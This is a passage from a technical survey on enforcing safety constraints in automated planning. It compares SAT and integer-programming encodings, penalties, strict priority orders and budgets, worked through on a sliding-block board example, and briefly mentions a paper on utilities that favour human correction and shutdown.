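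Mattmüller and Rintanen compared this encoding with a sequential one on a small transport problem and 20 planetary rover problems from the 2006 planning competition. They turned the rover problems' preferences into hard constraints and kept a random three per problem, because keeping them all would have made the problems unsolvable. Three problems were still unsolvable. On the other 17, the solver needed at most 2.5 seconds in total with the parallel encoding. With the sequential encoding, it needed at most 0.2 seconds on three problems, between 20 minutes and an hour on seven, and more than an hour on the other seven. The sequential times include time spent on formulas that the solver abandoned after two minutes. The parallel planner's total time was much longer than its solving time, reaching 573 seconds on the largest problem, because the program that wrote the formulas was slow.

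Behnke and Biundo (2018) showed in *X and more Parallelism* that the restriction is stricter than necessary. In the column example, the state after the step complies because the fragile block is at (2,2), so the red block's position no longer matters. Their improved encoding applies the restriction only to facts the solver relies on to satisfy the constraint at that time. Both slides can now share a step, but only if the fixed order puts the fragile block's slide first.

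Their other encoding, OnParallel, adds checkpoints inside the step. It divides the fixed order of actions into groups so that, within a group, every action has all the relevant effects of the actions after it. The formula checks the constraint after each group, where it represents only the relevant facts instead of the whole state. Few checkpoints are needed in practice. The largest rover problem had 3,976 actions and 58 groups.

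Behnke and Biundo also extended the original encoding to constraints with "next". They tested all the encodings on the rover problems and on problems about delivering packages by truck, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The new encodings were usually faster, though often only slightly. The gain was much greater when a rule with "next" limited how long a truck could stay at a location. On one of these problems, the original encoding needed 29 steps and 165 seconds, while OnParallel needed 15 steps and 6 seconds. Both plans contained 29 actions. OnParallel also took 84 seconds to solve a larger problem that no other encoding solved within the limit.

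Behnke and Biundo noticed that the 2007 encoding is closely related to Torres and Baier's automaton compiler. Both track the same parts of the constraint from state to state, but the compiler uses bookkeeping actions and the SAT encoding uses extra variables.

All these encodings guarantee that at least one order of the actions in each step complies, so the agent has to follow the order that the planner returns. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (Wang, Zhang and Mahajan, 2026) presents SMOOTHIE, which plans large changes to the configuration of computer networks. SMOOTHIE needs every order to comply, because operators may apply the updates within a step in any order. In one example, three routers have to drop their connections to an old server. If router D drops its connection before router C, traffic keeps flowing, but if C goes first, packets circulate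 between the two forever. An ∃-step planner could put all three updates in one step, which would allow operators to update C first.

SMOOTHIE allows a set of updates in one step only if every intermediate state is safe, whichever of the updates have been made so far. For m updates, there are 2ᵐ − 2 intermediate states, which an extended SAT solver handles together. On the board, this test would reject the two slides because column 2 is empty if the red block moves first. Even with this stricter test, SMOOTHIE's parallel plans fitted up to thousands of updates into at most three steps.

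### Fewest steps, fewest actions and least cost

A SAT planner that uses a sequential encoding and raises the horizon by one step at a time finds a plan with the fewest actions. If every action costs 1, the added cost of a constraint is the lowest satisfiable horizon with the constraint minus the lowest without it.

When a step can contain several actions, a plan with the lowest horizon has the fewest steps but not necessarily the fewest actions. On the second rover problem, Behnke and Biundo's planner found a plan with 13 actions in five steps using the original encoding, one with 14 actions in four steps using OnParallel, and one with 12 actions in four steps using another encoding. Rintanen notes that proving that a plan of n actions is the shortest may require testing for a plan of n − 1 actions in n − 1 separate steps, however few steps the parallel plan has. *Planning as Satisfiability*,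 an online overview of the field, says that the lowest horizon of a ∀-step plan generally has nothing to do with its cost or duration.

Even a sequential encoding can miss the cheapest plan if actions have different costs. Suppose sliding the fragile block costs 3 and sliding the red block costs 1. The only solution to the formula for horizon 3 is still the three-move plan, which costs 5. The careful plan costs 4, but it appears only at horizon 4. To find it, the planner can add a limit on the total cost, as *Polyscene* does, and try higher horizons. Weighted MaxSAT solvers can also minimise cost directly.

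*Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (Abdulaziz, 2021) gives a rule for when to stop. If a known plan costs C and every action costs at least c > 0, then no plan of equal or lower cost has more than C/c actions. In the example, a plan cheaper than the careful one would cost at most 3 and so have at most three moves. The formula for horizon 3 with a cost limit of 3 has no solution, which proves that the careful plan is the cheapest. The rule doesn't work if some actions are free, because a cheap plan can then be arbitrarily long.

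### What an unsatisfiable formula proves

The formula for horizon 3 has no solution when the fragile block must stay put, but the constraint can still be satisfied, as the four-move plan shows. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (2025) likewise notes that, in its own method, an unsatisfiable formula means only that no safe plan exists within the current bound, so the planner raises the bound. If no compliant plan exists, the planner can keep raising the bound forever, as it would if the fragile block started on the goal cell and could not move.

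One way to settle the question is to find a *completeness threshold*, a horizon long enough that if any plan exists, one exists within it. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so for a graph with N states, N − 1 steps are enough. The board has 72 states, so the threshold is 71. With the fragile block fixed on the goal cell, only eight states remain, so an unsatisfiable formula for horizon 7 proves that no compliant plan exists. For larger problems, this bound is usually too large to be useful. Abdulaziz's general formula, 2ⁿ − 1, would give a threshold of 262,143 from the 18 position variables alone.

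Abdulaziz compares tighter thresholds based on the shape of the graph. The *diameter* is the length of the longest shortest path between any two states where one is reachable from the other. It is a valid threshold for finding a plan but not for finding the cheapest one, since a two-step route can cost less than a direct one. The *recurrence diameter*, the length of the longest path that never repeats a state, is valid for both, but computing it is NP-hard even when the whole graph is written out.

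A safety constraint can invalidate a diameter that the planner computed without it. In a ring of six states, no state is more than three steps from another. Forbidding one state leaves a line of five, whose ends are four steps apart. The recurrence diameter can't grow in this way, because every path that avoids the forbidden states already existed in the full graph. For a constraint on sequences, the planner must also include the relevant history in the state. On the board, recording whether some event has happened could double the number of states to 144 and raise the simple threshold to 143.

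High horizons also take a long time to test. Rintanen shows that the last formulas without a solution often take the solver far longer than the first formulas with one. Planners can save time by testing several horizons at once and stopping at the first plan they find, but this does not rule out a shorter plan.

*Property directed reachability*, a method from hardware verification, can prove that no plan exists without testing such long formulas. *Property Directed Reachability for Automated Planning* adapted the method to planning and showed that it can use most standard SAT encodings. For each number of steps k, the planner keeps a condition that every state within k steps of the goal satisfies, though other states may satisfy it too. It runs the solver only on single steps and uses the results to tighten these conditions. If the conditions for k and k + 1 become the same and the initial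 state doesn't satisfy them, no plan of any length exists.

When the fragile block is fixed on the goal cell, the condition "the fragile block is not at (3,1)" is enough, because no permitted slide can make it true. The states that fail the condition therefore form the kind of unsolvability certificate that Eriksson and colleagues defined for search planners. *Certified Unsolvability for SAT Planning with Property Directed Reachability* (Eriksson and Helmert, 2020) shows how the method can produce these certificates with only small changes.

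## Constraints in integer linear programs

An integer linear program (ILP) can describe the same plans as a SAT formula, again up to a chosen horizon. It uses numbers instead of truth values and has an objective to minimise, so a designer can state costs and numeric limits directly.

### The board in equations

For horizon T, let x(b, c, t) be 1 if block b is in cell c at time t and 0 otherwise. Let y(a, t) be 1 if slide a takes place in step t, which leads from time t to time t + 1, and 0 otherwise. The program minimises the sum of cost(a) · y(a, t) over all slides and steps. In the table, "in" and "out" are the sums of the y variables for block b's slides into and out of cell c in step t.

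| Requirement | Equation or inequality | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | x(red, (1,1), 0) = 1, and so on | 18 |
| Goal | x(red, (3,1), T) = 1 | 1 |
| Effects | x(b, c, t + 1) = x(b, c, t) + in − out | 18 per step |
| A block can leave only the cell it is in | out ≤ x(b, c, t) | 18 per step |
| A block can enter only an empty cell | x(b, c, t + 1) + x(other block, c, t) ≤ 1 | 18 per step |
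| At most one move | sum of all y(a, t) ≤ 1 | 1 per step |

The effects equation also replaces the frame axioms, because a position can't change without a slide. At horizon 3, the program has 216 variables, the same as the SAT formula, but 184 constraints instead of 4,087 clauses. Most of the reduction comes from the last row, where one inequality replaces 1,128 clauses.

*On the Use of Integer Programming Models in AI Planning* (Vossen, Ball and colleagues, 1999) gave an early general encoding of planning problems as integer linear programs. It required only the action variables to be whole numbers, since the variables for facts then take whole values automatically, as do those for the board.

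The program minimises cost over all plans within the horizon. If sliding the fragile block costs 3, as in the SAT example, the program for horizon 4 returns the careful plan without a separate limit on cost.

### Safety rules as inequalities

Any clause can be written as an inequality. For example, "A, or not B, or C" becomes A + (1 − B) + C ≥ 1. An ILP can therefore include every safety rule from the SAT encoding, and it can also limit a weighted total.

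| Constraint | In the ILP | Added at horizon T |
|---|---|---|
| Never slide the fragile block | y(a, t) = 0 for each of its slides | 24T |
| The fragile block is never in the centre | x(fragile, (2,2), t) = 0 | T + 1 |
| The red block is never directly above the fragile block | x(red, upper cell, t) + x(fragile, lower cell, t) ≤ 1 | 6(T + 1) |
| Column 2 is never empty | sum of the six position variables for column 2 ≥ 1 | T + 1 |
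| Total wear on the fragile block is at most 4 | 3 · (vertical slides) + 2 · (horizontal slides) ≤ 4 | 1 |

The wear limit allows the three-move plan, which causes 3 units of wear. It excludes the plan that pushes the fragile block up and later puts it back (6 units) and the plans that slide it right and then up (5 units).

Collision rules in robot planners take the same form. *An Effective Algorithmic Framework for Near Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2015) uses linear inequalities to stop robots colliding at a junction or on the path between two junctions. *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs* (2015) finds each robot's shortest path ignoring the others, uses the length of the longest as the first horizon, and raises the horizon until the program has a solution. *Fast and Near-Optimal Collision-Free Robot Scheduling On Paths* (2025) has a variable for each robot, place and time,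 and proves that its constraints guarantee a collision-free schedule.

Weighted limits are much more awkward to encode in SAT. Suppose a plan of 20 steps may slide the fragile block at most ten times. Even with one variable per step for "the fragile block slides", a direct encoding needs 167,960 clauses, one for each set of eleven steps. Helper variables can keep a running total instead, but Kautz and Walser (1999) point out in *State-space Planning by Integer Optimization* that having one for every possible total usually requires too many variables, while storing the totals in binary requires a huge number of clauses for the arithmetic.

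ILP-PLAN also handles quantities that go up and down, such as fuel. A numeric variable holds the fuel level at each step, an equation links each level to the next, and a lower bound keeps the fuel from running out. On a problem with five passengers, five airports and nine steps, the commercial solver CPLEX found the plan that used the least fuel in about 15 minutes.

Conditions that contain an "or" need more care. Kautz and Walser mention the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals cross a river, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. They write this as one inequality, missionaries ≥ cannibals. In the usual puzzle, with three of each, that is too strict, because a bank with only cannibals is safe. The inequality would force the two numbers to be equal on both banks at all times, so every crossing would have to carry one of each and nobody would make any progress.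 The correct rule for a bank with m missionaries and c cannibals needs a helper variable z, which is 0 or 1:

m ≤ 3z and c ≤ m + 3(1 − z)

If z is 0, there are no missionaries on the bank and any number of cannibals is allowed. If z is 1, the cannibals can't outnumber the missionaries.

### Half a shove

Solving an ILP is hard in general, but if the variables may take fractional values, the problem becomes its *linear relaxation*, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. Every plan within the horizon is also a solution of the relaxation, so the relaxation's lowest cost is a lower bound on the cost of any such plan. A solution of the relaxation need not be a plan, though.

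Suppose each slide of the fragile block has a 2% risk of breaking it, and the designer allows a total risk of 1%. The constraint is 2 · (number of slides of the fragile block) ≤ 1. No compliant plan can slide the fragile block, so the lowest-cost compliant plan is the four-move route round it. At horizon 4, however, the relaxation has a solution with cost 2.5 in which every slide has the value ½.

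| Step | Half-slides | Red block afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | fragile (2,1) → (2,2) | All in (1,1) |
| Second | red (1,1) → (2,1) | Half in (1,1), half in (2,1) |
| Third | red (1,1) → (2,1) and red (2,1) → (3,1) | Half in (2,1), half in (3,1) |
| Fourth | red (2,1) → (3,1) | All in (3,1) |

This solution satisfies every inequality, including the risk limit, since half a slide has a 1% risk. But nobody can perform half a slide. Rounding the halves up breaks the risk limit and puts two slides in the third step, while rounding them down leaves both blocks where they started.

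*Branch-and-bound* is the standard way to get from the relaxation to a plan. The solver picks a variable with a fractional value and creates two subproblems, setting the variable to 0 in one and 1 in the other. In this example, it might pick the shove in the first step. Setting that to 1 exceeds the risk limit, so the subproblem has no solution. Setting it to 0 raises the relaxation's lowest cost to 3.5. Since every plan has a whole-number cost, no compliant plan can cost less than 4, so the careful plan is optimal. In general, the solver drops a subproblem when its relaxation has no solution, has a whole-number solution, or can't improve on the best plan found so far.

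The wording of a constraint affects how much the solver has to branch. The risk limit allows at most half a slide, and the number of slides in a plan is a whole number, so the designer could write "slides of the fragile block = 0" instead. Both versions allow the same plans, but with the second, the relaxation at horizon 4 has only one solution, the careful plan, so the solver doesn't need to branch.

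An encoding is *stronger* than another if it allows the same plans but its relaxation has fewer fractional solutions. The limit of one move per step is another example. A separate inequality for each pair of slides would allow all 48 slides to have the value ½, but the single sum in the table rules this out.

Helper variables like z tend to weaken an encoding. The linear relaxation allows z = ½, and one missionary and two cannibals on a bank then satisfy both inequalities. Salvagnin and Zanella, in *MIP Formulations for Delete-Free AI Planning*, describe a similar trade-off for problems where actions never make facts false. Numbering the facts in the order they become true gives a compact program with a weak relaxation. A stronger alternative can need a number of constraints proportional to the cube of the number of facts. Salvagnin and Zanella do better than both by adding some constraints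 only when a proposed solution violates them.

### Better encodings

SAT researchers had doubted that the linear relaxation would help with logical problems. The inequality for a clause with two or more literals holds whenever every variable is ½, so the relaxation often doesn't indicate which values to choose.

Vossen and colleagues found that a direct translation of a SAT encoding solved only 4 of 13 test problems within a limit of 2,500 subproblems. They replaced the fact variables with variables that record whether, in each step, an action adds the fact, uses it and leaves it true, or uses it and deletes it, or whether nothing affects it. This *state-change* encoding solved all 13. On one delivery problem, its relaxation gave a lower bound of 20 actions, compared with six for the direct translation.

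The SAT planner BlackBox solved 12 of the 13 problems and was faster on 11 of those, often by a factor of ten or more. The state-change encoding usually found shorter plans, and on one problem its plan had 66 actions while BlackBox's had 90. Vossen and colleagues gave both planners the right horizon in advance and stopped the ILP solver at its first plan, so these plans were not necessarily the shortest.

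*Loosely Coupled Formulations for Automated Planning* (Van den Briel, Vossen and Kambhampati, 2011) took the idea further by giving each part of the state its own network. On the board, each block would have a network with nine points, and a plan would be a pair of compatible paths through the two networks. Some of the paper's encodings allow several changes in one step, which shortens the horizon, but the solver may then select actions that can't be carried out in any order. Ruling out every such combination in advance could take exponentially many inequalities, so the solver adds them as needed. In one example, three actions can't all share a step, but the relaxation gives them the values 0.8, 1 and 0.8. The solver excludes this solution by adding an inequality that limits their sum to 2.

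The best of these encodings were competitive with SATPLAN04, which was no longer among the best SAT planners. As in SAT, encodings that allow several actions per step can leave unsafe states within a step undetected.

### Counting actions without time

*Operator counting* removes time from the program. Each action has one variable, which counts how many times the action occurs in the whole plan. Pommerening, Röger and colleagues, in *Heuristics for Cost-Optimal Classical Planning Based on Linear Programming*, define an operator-counting constraint as a set of linear inequalities that every plan's action counts satisfy. Minimising total cost under such constraints gives a lower bound on plan cost, which A* can use as an admissible heuristic.

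*Net-change constraints* compare how often a plan makes a fact true with how often it makes it false. The red block has to leave (1,1) once more than it enters, and enter (3,1) once more than it leaves. The lowest-cost counts that satisfy all the net-change constraints on the board are two red slides to the right, at a cost of 2. No plan has these counts, because the fragile block is in the way. The constraints allow them because the red block empties (2,1) when it leaves, which offsets the need for the cell to be empty beforehand.

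A *landmark constraint* requires every plan to contain at least one action from a given set. Only three slides are possible in the initial state: the red block up, the fragile block up and the fragile block right. Every plan must therefore include at least one of them, and adding this constraint raises the bound to 3, the true cost.

Forbidding or limiting actions is easy in this model. If the designer sets the counts of all the fragile block's slides to 0, the landmark constraint forces the red block to slide up, and the bound rises to 4, which is again the true cost. A wear limit is still one inequality. The designer can also keep the fragile block out of the centre by setting the counts of the four slides that lead there to 0.

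But the model can't state that two facts are never true at the same moment. Suppose the floor under (2,1) and (3,1) is too weak to hold both blocks at once. The following two plans use the same four slides:

- Fragile right, fragile up, red right, red right
- Fragile right, red right, fragile up, red right

The first plan is safe. The second is not, because after two moves the red block is at (2,1) and the fragile block is at (3,1). Both plans use each action the same number of times, so no inequality on action counts can allow the first and exclude the second. In the ILP with time steps, the rule can be written as one inequality per time step, which limits the sum of the four position variables to 1.

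A search planner can still use operator counting with such a rule if it enforces the rule by pruning and uses the counts only to estimate the remaining cost. Pommerening and colleagues tested these estimates on 1,396 problems without added safety constraints. A* solved 630 with net-change constraints, 744 with landmark constraints and 788 with both. With LM-cut, the leading heuristic at the time, it solved 763. Adding a third group of constraints reduced the total from 788 to 763, because the planner has to solve a linear program for every state it evaluates and the extra accuracy did not make up for the extra time.

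*Operator-Counting Heuristics for Domain-Independent Dynamic Programming* (Singh, Pommerening and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models with a condition that every visited state must satisfy. The program uses this condition to calculate how much each action can change a given quantity. If the condition rules out an action entirely, the program sets that action's count to 0. The condition therefore affects the estimate only through individual actions, and the search still has to check the condition in each state.

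The results depended heavily on the problem. On a pick-up and delivery problem, the search solved 979 of 1,178 instances with the new estimates, compared with 899 with estimates written by experts. On bin packing, it solved at most 210 of 1,615 with the new estimates, compared with 900. These figures are for runs with up to two hours of preparation per instance on top of 30 minutes of search. When the preparation had to fit within the 30 minutes, the advantage on pick-up and delivery disappeared.

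### Choosing between ILP and SAT

ILP is the better choice when the constraints or the objective involve sums, such as total wear, fuel or risk, or the total cost of actions with different costs. It works best when the linear relaxation gives a bound close to the true cost, as it does on the board once the risk limit is rewritten. SAT is usually better when the rules are purely logical and the designer mainly needs to know whether a compliant plan exists. Kautz and Walser acknowledge that branch-and-bound is relatively inefficient on such problems. They couldn't solve their own delivery problems with it, so they used a randomised search, which found plans of 42 to 71 actions. A SAT planner's plans for those problems averaged 63 to 86 actions.

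The direct comparisons by Vossen's and van den Briel's teams are weak evidence about current solvers because they are old and neither tested safety constraints. As with SAT, if an ILP has no solution, this proves only that no compliant plan exists within the horizon.

A designer who needs both kinds of constraint can combine the methods. *Sequencing Operator Counts* (Davies, Pearce and colleagues, 2015) uses an integer program to propose action counts and a SAT solver to look for an order that works. If there is none, the SAT solver returns a new inequality for the integer program. On the board, the first proposal might be two red slides to the right, and the new inequality would require at least one action to occur more often. The SAT solver took less than a second for 99% of these checks, although 0.01% took more than five minutes. Kaizer, Pereira and Ritt, in *Sequencing Operator Counts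 with State-Space Search*, later got better results by replacing the SAT solver with a state-space search.

Davies and colleagues note that the SAT part can include more constraints. The designer could therefore put a wear limit in the integer program and the weak-floor rule in the SAT formula, as long as the formula represents every state between moves.

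## Hard constraints, penalties and budgets

Compilation, pruning, SAT formulas and integer programs can all enforce the same rule, so the choice among them mainly affects how long planning takes. How strictly the planner must follow the rule affects which plan it returns.

For a plan π, let C(π) be its cost and V(π) be how much it violates the safety constraint. On the board, V(π) is the number of times the fragile block slides. The designer has four options.

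| Method | What the planner looks for |
|---|---|
| Hard constraint | The lowest C(π) among plans with V(π) = 0 |
| Penalty p | The lowest C(π) + p · V(π) |
| Strict priority order | The lowest V(π), and among plans that tie on V, the lowest C(π) |
| Budget B | The lowest C(π) among plans with V(π) ≤ B |

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates the differences with a path to a target near an unsafe region, where V is the share of the path inside the region. The hard constraint and the priority order produce a path around the region. A penalty, or a budget above zero, can produce a shorter path that cuts through it.

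### How large a penalty has to be

On the 3 by 3 board, a penalty of p per slide protects the fragile block only if p is greater than 1. That threshold depends on the layout. Take a board with three columns and h rows, where h is at least 3 and the middle column is open only in the top and bottom rows. With h = 4 it looks like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | | | |
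| Row 3 | | closed | |
| Row 2 | | closed | |
| Row 1 | red | fragile | goal for red |

To avoid the fragile block, the red block has to climb h − 1 rows, cross two columns and come down h − 1 rows, which takes 2h moves. The planner can instead slide the fragile block right and then up, and send the red block along the bottom row. That takes four moves, two of them by the fragile block, so the plan's cost is 4 + 2p. Sliding the fragile block only once doesn't help. Sliding it right leaves it on the goal cell, and if the red block first moves up so that the fragile block can slide left, the red block still has to go over the top.

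The planner therefore complies only if 2h < 4 + 2p, which means

p > h − 2

Any fixed penalty fails on a tall enough board. A penalty of 100 protects the fragile block on boards of up to 101 rows and produces a tie at 102. At 103 rows, the compliant plan costs 206 and the disturbing plan costs 204, so the planner chooses the disturbing plan. A designer who tested only boards of up to 100 rows would not see a violation.

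In general, let C* be the cost of the cheapest compliant plan. The penalised planner is certain to comply if, for every plan π that violates the constraint,

p > (C* − C(π)) / V(π)

A penalty this large is *exact*, meaning the penalised problem has the same optimal plans as the problem with the hard constraint. If V counts whole violations, any p above the cost added by the constraint is enough. On the tall board the added cost is 2h − 4, but the threshold is half that because the disturbing plan incurs the penalty twice.

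The designer doesn't know C* before solving the problem, but an upper bound will do. If the fragile block stays put, the red block has 2h + 1 possible positions, and a cheapest plan never visits one twice, so it has at most 2h moves. Setting p = 2h is therefore safe on a board of height h. The designer has to recompute it for every board, though, and many problems have no such convenient bound. Gerevini and Long note that for a constraint to outrank resource use, its weight has to exceed any possible consumption, which may be impossible to determine. They suggest minimising a bounded score instead:

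(number of violations) + 1 − 1/t

where t is the total time of the plan. As long as every plan takes at least one unit of time, the part that depends on t stays between 0 and 1, so a single violation outweighs any delay. If each disturbing plan on the tall board counts as one violation, the four-move plan scores 1.75 and the compliant plan scores less than 1 at any height. The drawback is that this score is not a sum of action costs, which is what most cost-minimising planners work with.

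These thresholds also assume that the planner returns an optimal plan. Some planners guarantee only that the plan costs at most w times the optimum. On the 3 by 3 board with p above 1, the optimum is 4, so such a planner may still return the three-move plan if 3 + p ≤ 4w. Preventing this requires a penalty above 4w − 3, which is 5 when w = 2. A planner with no such guarantee may violate the constraint at any penalty. With a hard constraint, every plan the planner can return complies.

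### Putting safety strictly first

A strict priority order needs no threshold, because cost only breaks ties. On the tall board, it selects the compliant plan for every h. It also extends to several rules ranked by importance.

If the possible violations are limited in number and size, weights can reproduce a strict priority order exactly. *Answer Set Planning Under Action Costs* (2011) uses powers of two as weights. With four items, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is greater than the sum of the later ones, so no combination of lower-priority items can outweigh a higher-priority one.

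*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies the same idea to an AI system that should accept correction and shutdown. The system has five separate utilities that reward, in order of priority, deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The proof assumes that the task utility lies between −B and B. One condition is that the weight on truthfulness exceeds half the weight on avoiding irreversible effects plus B times the weight on the task. If B grows, the safety weights have to grow with it, just as p has to grow with h.

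When outcomes are uncertain, no finite penalty can rule out every unsafe plan. Suppose the three-move plan only had a probability ε of breaking the fragile block, and breakage carried a penalty P. The planner would compare 3 + εP with 4 and take the risk whenever ε is below 1/P. A larger P lowers the acceptable risk but never removes it, whereas a strict priority order rejects the plan at any ε above zero. Shakerinava and colleagues formalise this with an axiom called *Safety First*, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. They show that such preferences cannot be represented by a single number to maximise, but can be represented by a pair of numbers compared in order.

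That strictness can also be a fault. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a literal "do not kill" might forbid a robot to drive at all. Two routes also rarely carry exactly the same risk, so a planner that strictly ranks risk above cost would almost always choose on risk alone. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict orders suit only objectives that nobody should trade off, and that such objectives may be uncommon. They also cite an earlier algorithm that lets a plan fall somewhat short of the best value on one objective in order to do better on the next.

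### When no compliant plan exists

If the board is reduced to three columns and two rows and the top middle cell is closed, the red block can reach column 3 only through (2,1), where the fragile block stands. Every plan therefore has to move the fragile block. The lowest-cost plan slides the fragile block right and then up, then slides the red block along the bottom row.

| Method | 3 by 3 board | Tall board | 3 by 2 board |
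|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Goes round | Goes round | Reports failure |
| Penalty p | Goes round if p > 1 | Goes round if p > h − 2 | Moves the block at any p |
| Strict priority order | Goes round | Goes round | Moves the block |
| Budget B | Goes round only if B = 0 | Goes round if B is 0 or 1 | Reports failure if B is 0 or 1 |

A penalty affects how plans are ranked, but it cannot make the planner reject all of them. On the 3 by 2 board, a penalty of a million brings the plan's cost to 2,000,004, but the planner still returns it because no available plan has a lower cost.

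One argument for refusing to return a plan is that the failure reveals a conflict between the goal and the constraint. Somebody can then open the closed cell, move the fragile block by hand or give up the goal. A penalised planner resolves the conflict without human input, using a penalty that the designer set before anyone knew about this case. Weld and Etzioni favoured refusal when they gave their constraints priority over the goal.

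A second argument is that a planner allowed to violate a rule whenever it finds no compliant plan can do so by mistake. Anything that keeps it from finding a compliant plan also lets it break the rule. On the 3 by 3 board, a planner with a priority order and a horizon of three moves would shove the fragile block, although a safe plan needs just one more move.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, add an argument about accountability in training neural networks, where developers often add a safety requirement to the objective with a fixed weight. If the requirement is instead stated as a limit, others can check and contest it, and relaxing it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

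Proceeding despite a violation can be justified when doing nothing is also harmful or when every option breaks some rule. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) presents an algorithm for vehicles that cannot reach their destination without breaking a road rule. The algorithm chooses which rules to break and keeps the total violation as low as possible. In one demonstration, a driverless golf cart overtook a stalled vehicle and then returned to its own lane. If the lane rule had been a hard constraint, the cart would have had to wait behind the stalled vehicle.

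The better choice therefore depends on whether stopping is safe. On the 3 by 2 board, nothing happens to either block while the planner waits for instructions, so refusing only causes a delay. But a car that stops in moving traffic creates a new danger.

Designers of self-driving cars can decide in advance which rules the car may break when it cannot keep them all. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a *rulebook*, which ranks the rules and scores how badly each is violated, for example by how far the car crosses the lane divider. Some pairs of rules may be unranked relative to each other. The method in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) starts by treating the rules as hard constraints. If no trajectory satisfies them all, it relaxes the least important first. In one test, the least important rule was the minimum speed,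 and once it was relaxed the car slowed down and kept every other rule. Work on priority orders continues, including *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026).

A designer can also make a penalised planner refuse a task by checking its plan before execution. If the penalty is large enough to be exact whenever a compliant plan exists, an optimal plan that contains a violation proves that no compliant plan exists. On the 3 by 2 board, a compliant plan could have at most three moves, so a penalty of 10 is large enough. The check can then block the plan, and a person can look at the least harmful alternative before deciding.

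### Trade-offs that no weight selects

The designer may want something between the safest plan and the cheapest. Suppose a planner has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | Cost | Risk | Cost + λ · risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 10 | 10 + 10λ |
| Middle | 16 | 5 | 16 + 5λ |
| Safe | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Here λ is the penalty per unit of risk. The middle plan beats the direct plan only if λ is above 1.2, and it beats the safe plan only if λ is below 0.8. No value of λ satisfies both. As λ rises, the planner switches from the direct plan to the safe plan at λ = 1, where both score 20 and the middle plan scores 21. With the budget "risk at most 5", the planner rules out the direct plan and selects the middle one.

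No weight selects the middle plan because, on a graph of cost against risk, it lies above the straight line from the direct plan to the safe plan. At risk 5, the line is at a cost of 15, and the middle plan costs 16. If it cost 14, any weight between 0.8 and 1.2 would select it. Ramirez and colleagues state the general rule that a weighted sum can reach only the trade-offs on the *convex envelope*, the lower boundary formed by such lines, while budgets can reach every efficient trade-off.

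The failure comes from penalising all risk. If the planner adds a penalty of q only for each unit of risk above 5, the three scores are 10 + 5q, 16 and 20, and the planner selects the middle plan for any q above 1.2. This is again an exact penalty, applied to the excess over the budget. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism.

*Lagrange multipliers* connect weights to budgets. Let

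Φ(λ) = the minimum over all plans of [cost + λ · (risk − 5)]

where the multiplier λ is at least zero and acts as a price on exceeding the budget. For a plan within the budget, the added term is zero or negative, so Φ(λ) can't exceed the cost of the best such plan. Each λ therefore gives a lower bound. In the example, Φ(λ) is the smallest of 10 + 5λ, 16 and 20 − 5λ. It is highest at λ = 1, where it equals 15. The best plan within the budget costs 16, and the difference of 1 is the *duality gap*.

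Choosing the direct plan half the time and the safe plan the other half gives an average cost of 15, which equals the bound, and an average risk of 5. The linear relaxation of an integer program mixes plans in the same way when its solution includes half a shove. Planners that can choose actions at random can execute such a mixture, and Shakerinava and colleagues note that an optimal policy may have to randomise when a budget limits expected violations. The average risk then meets the limit, but half of the runs in this example have twice the permitted risk.

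*Solving the Constrained Random Disambiguation Path Problem via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2025) uses multipliers to search for routes with a limit on the cost of inspecting possible obstacles. It starts with the lowest-cost route, which corresponds to λ = 0, and one that needs no inspection, then adjusts λ between them. Applied to the three plans, the method would start with the direct and safe plans and try λ = 1, where their scores are equal. It would find nothing better there and return the safe plan, at a cost of 20. The designer would also know that no plan within the budget costs less than 15. *Good and Bad Optimization Models* (2021) recommends using such a bound to judge how far a route could be from the optimum.

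An exact search has to track the risk used so far along with the state. It can discard a route to a state only if another route there is at least as good in both cost and risk, so it may have to store many routes to the same state. Abdulaziz does something similar in SAT by making the plan's running cost part of the state. Ahmadi, Raith and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Constrained Pathfinding with Enhanced Bidirectional A* Search*, searched from both ends of the route with better pruning, which was in some cases more than a hundred times faster than earlier methods. *Efficient Solution of Discrete Subproblems Arising in Integer Optimal Control* (2022) uses the lower bound from multipliers as the heuristic for A*, which then searches to close the gap between that bound and the optimum.

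Limits are often easier to set than weights. In one of Ramirez and colleagues' experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average to within a percentage point of the target. Among the weights that met the requirement, the one that came closest to the target gave 74% accuracy. They then used a multiplier that rose during training while the average was below 70% and fell while it was above. When they used the same 20 values to set the size of these adjustments, 15 reached the target, with 84% accuracy. If a multiplier never stops growing, it often means that no solution satisfies the constraint. The multiplier would grow this way on the 3 by 2 board, where every plan moves the fragile block.

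Ramirez and colleagues adjust a network gradually in their experiments, so their results provide little evidence about choosing among separate plans. With the three plans above, the multiplier would oscillate around 1 and the planner would alternate between the direct and safe plans.

A risk budget doesn't penalise risk below its limit, so the planner will use the whole allowance to save a single unit of cost. The designer can correct this by adding a small penalty for that risk. A limit on each plan also doesn't limit the total risk over many plans. A robot that takes a 1% risk of an accident on each of 100 independent tasks has about a 63% chance of at least one accident.

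### Preferences in PDDL3

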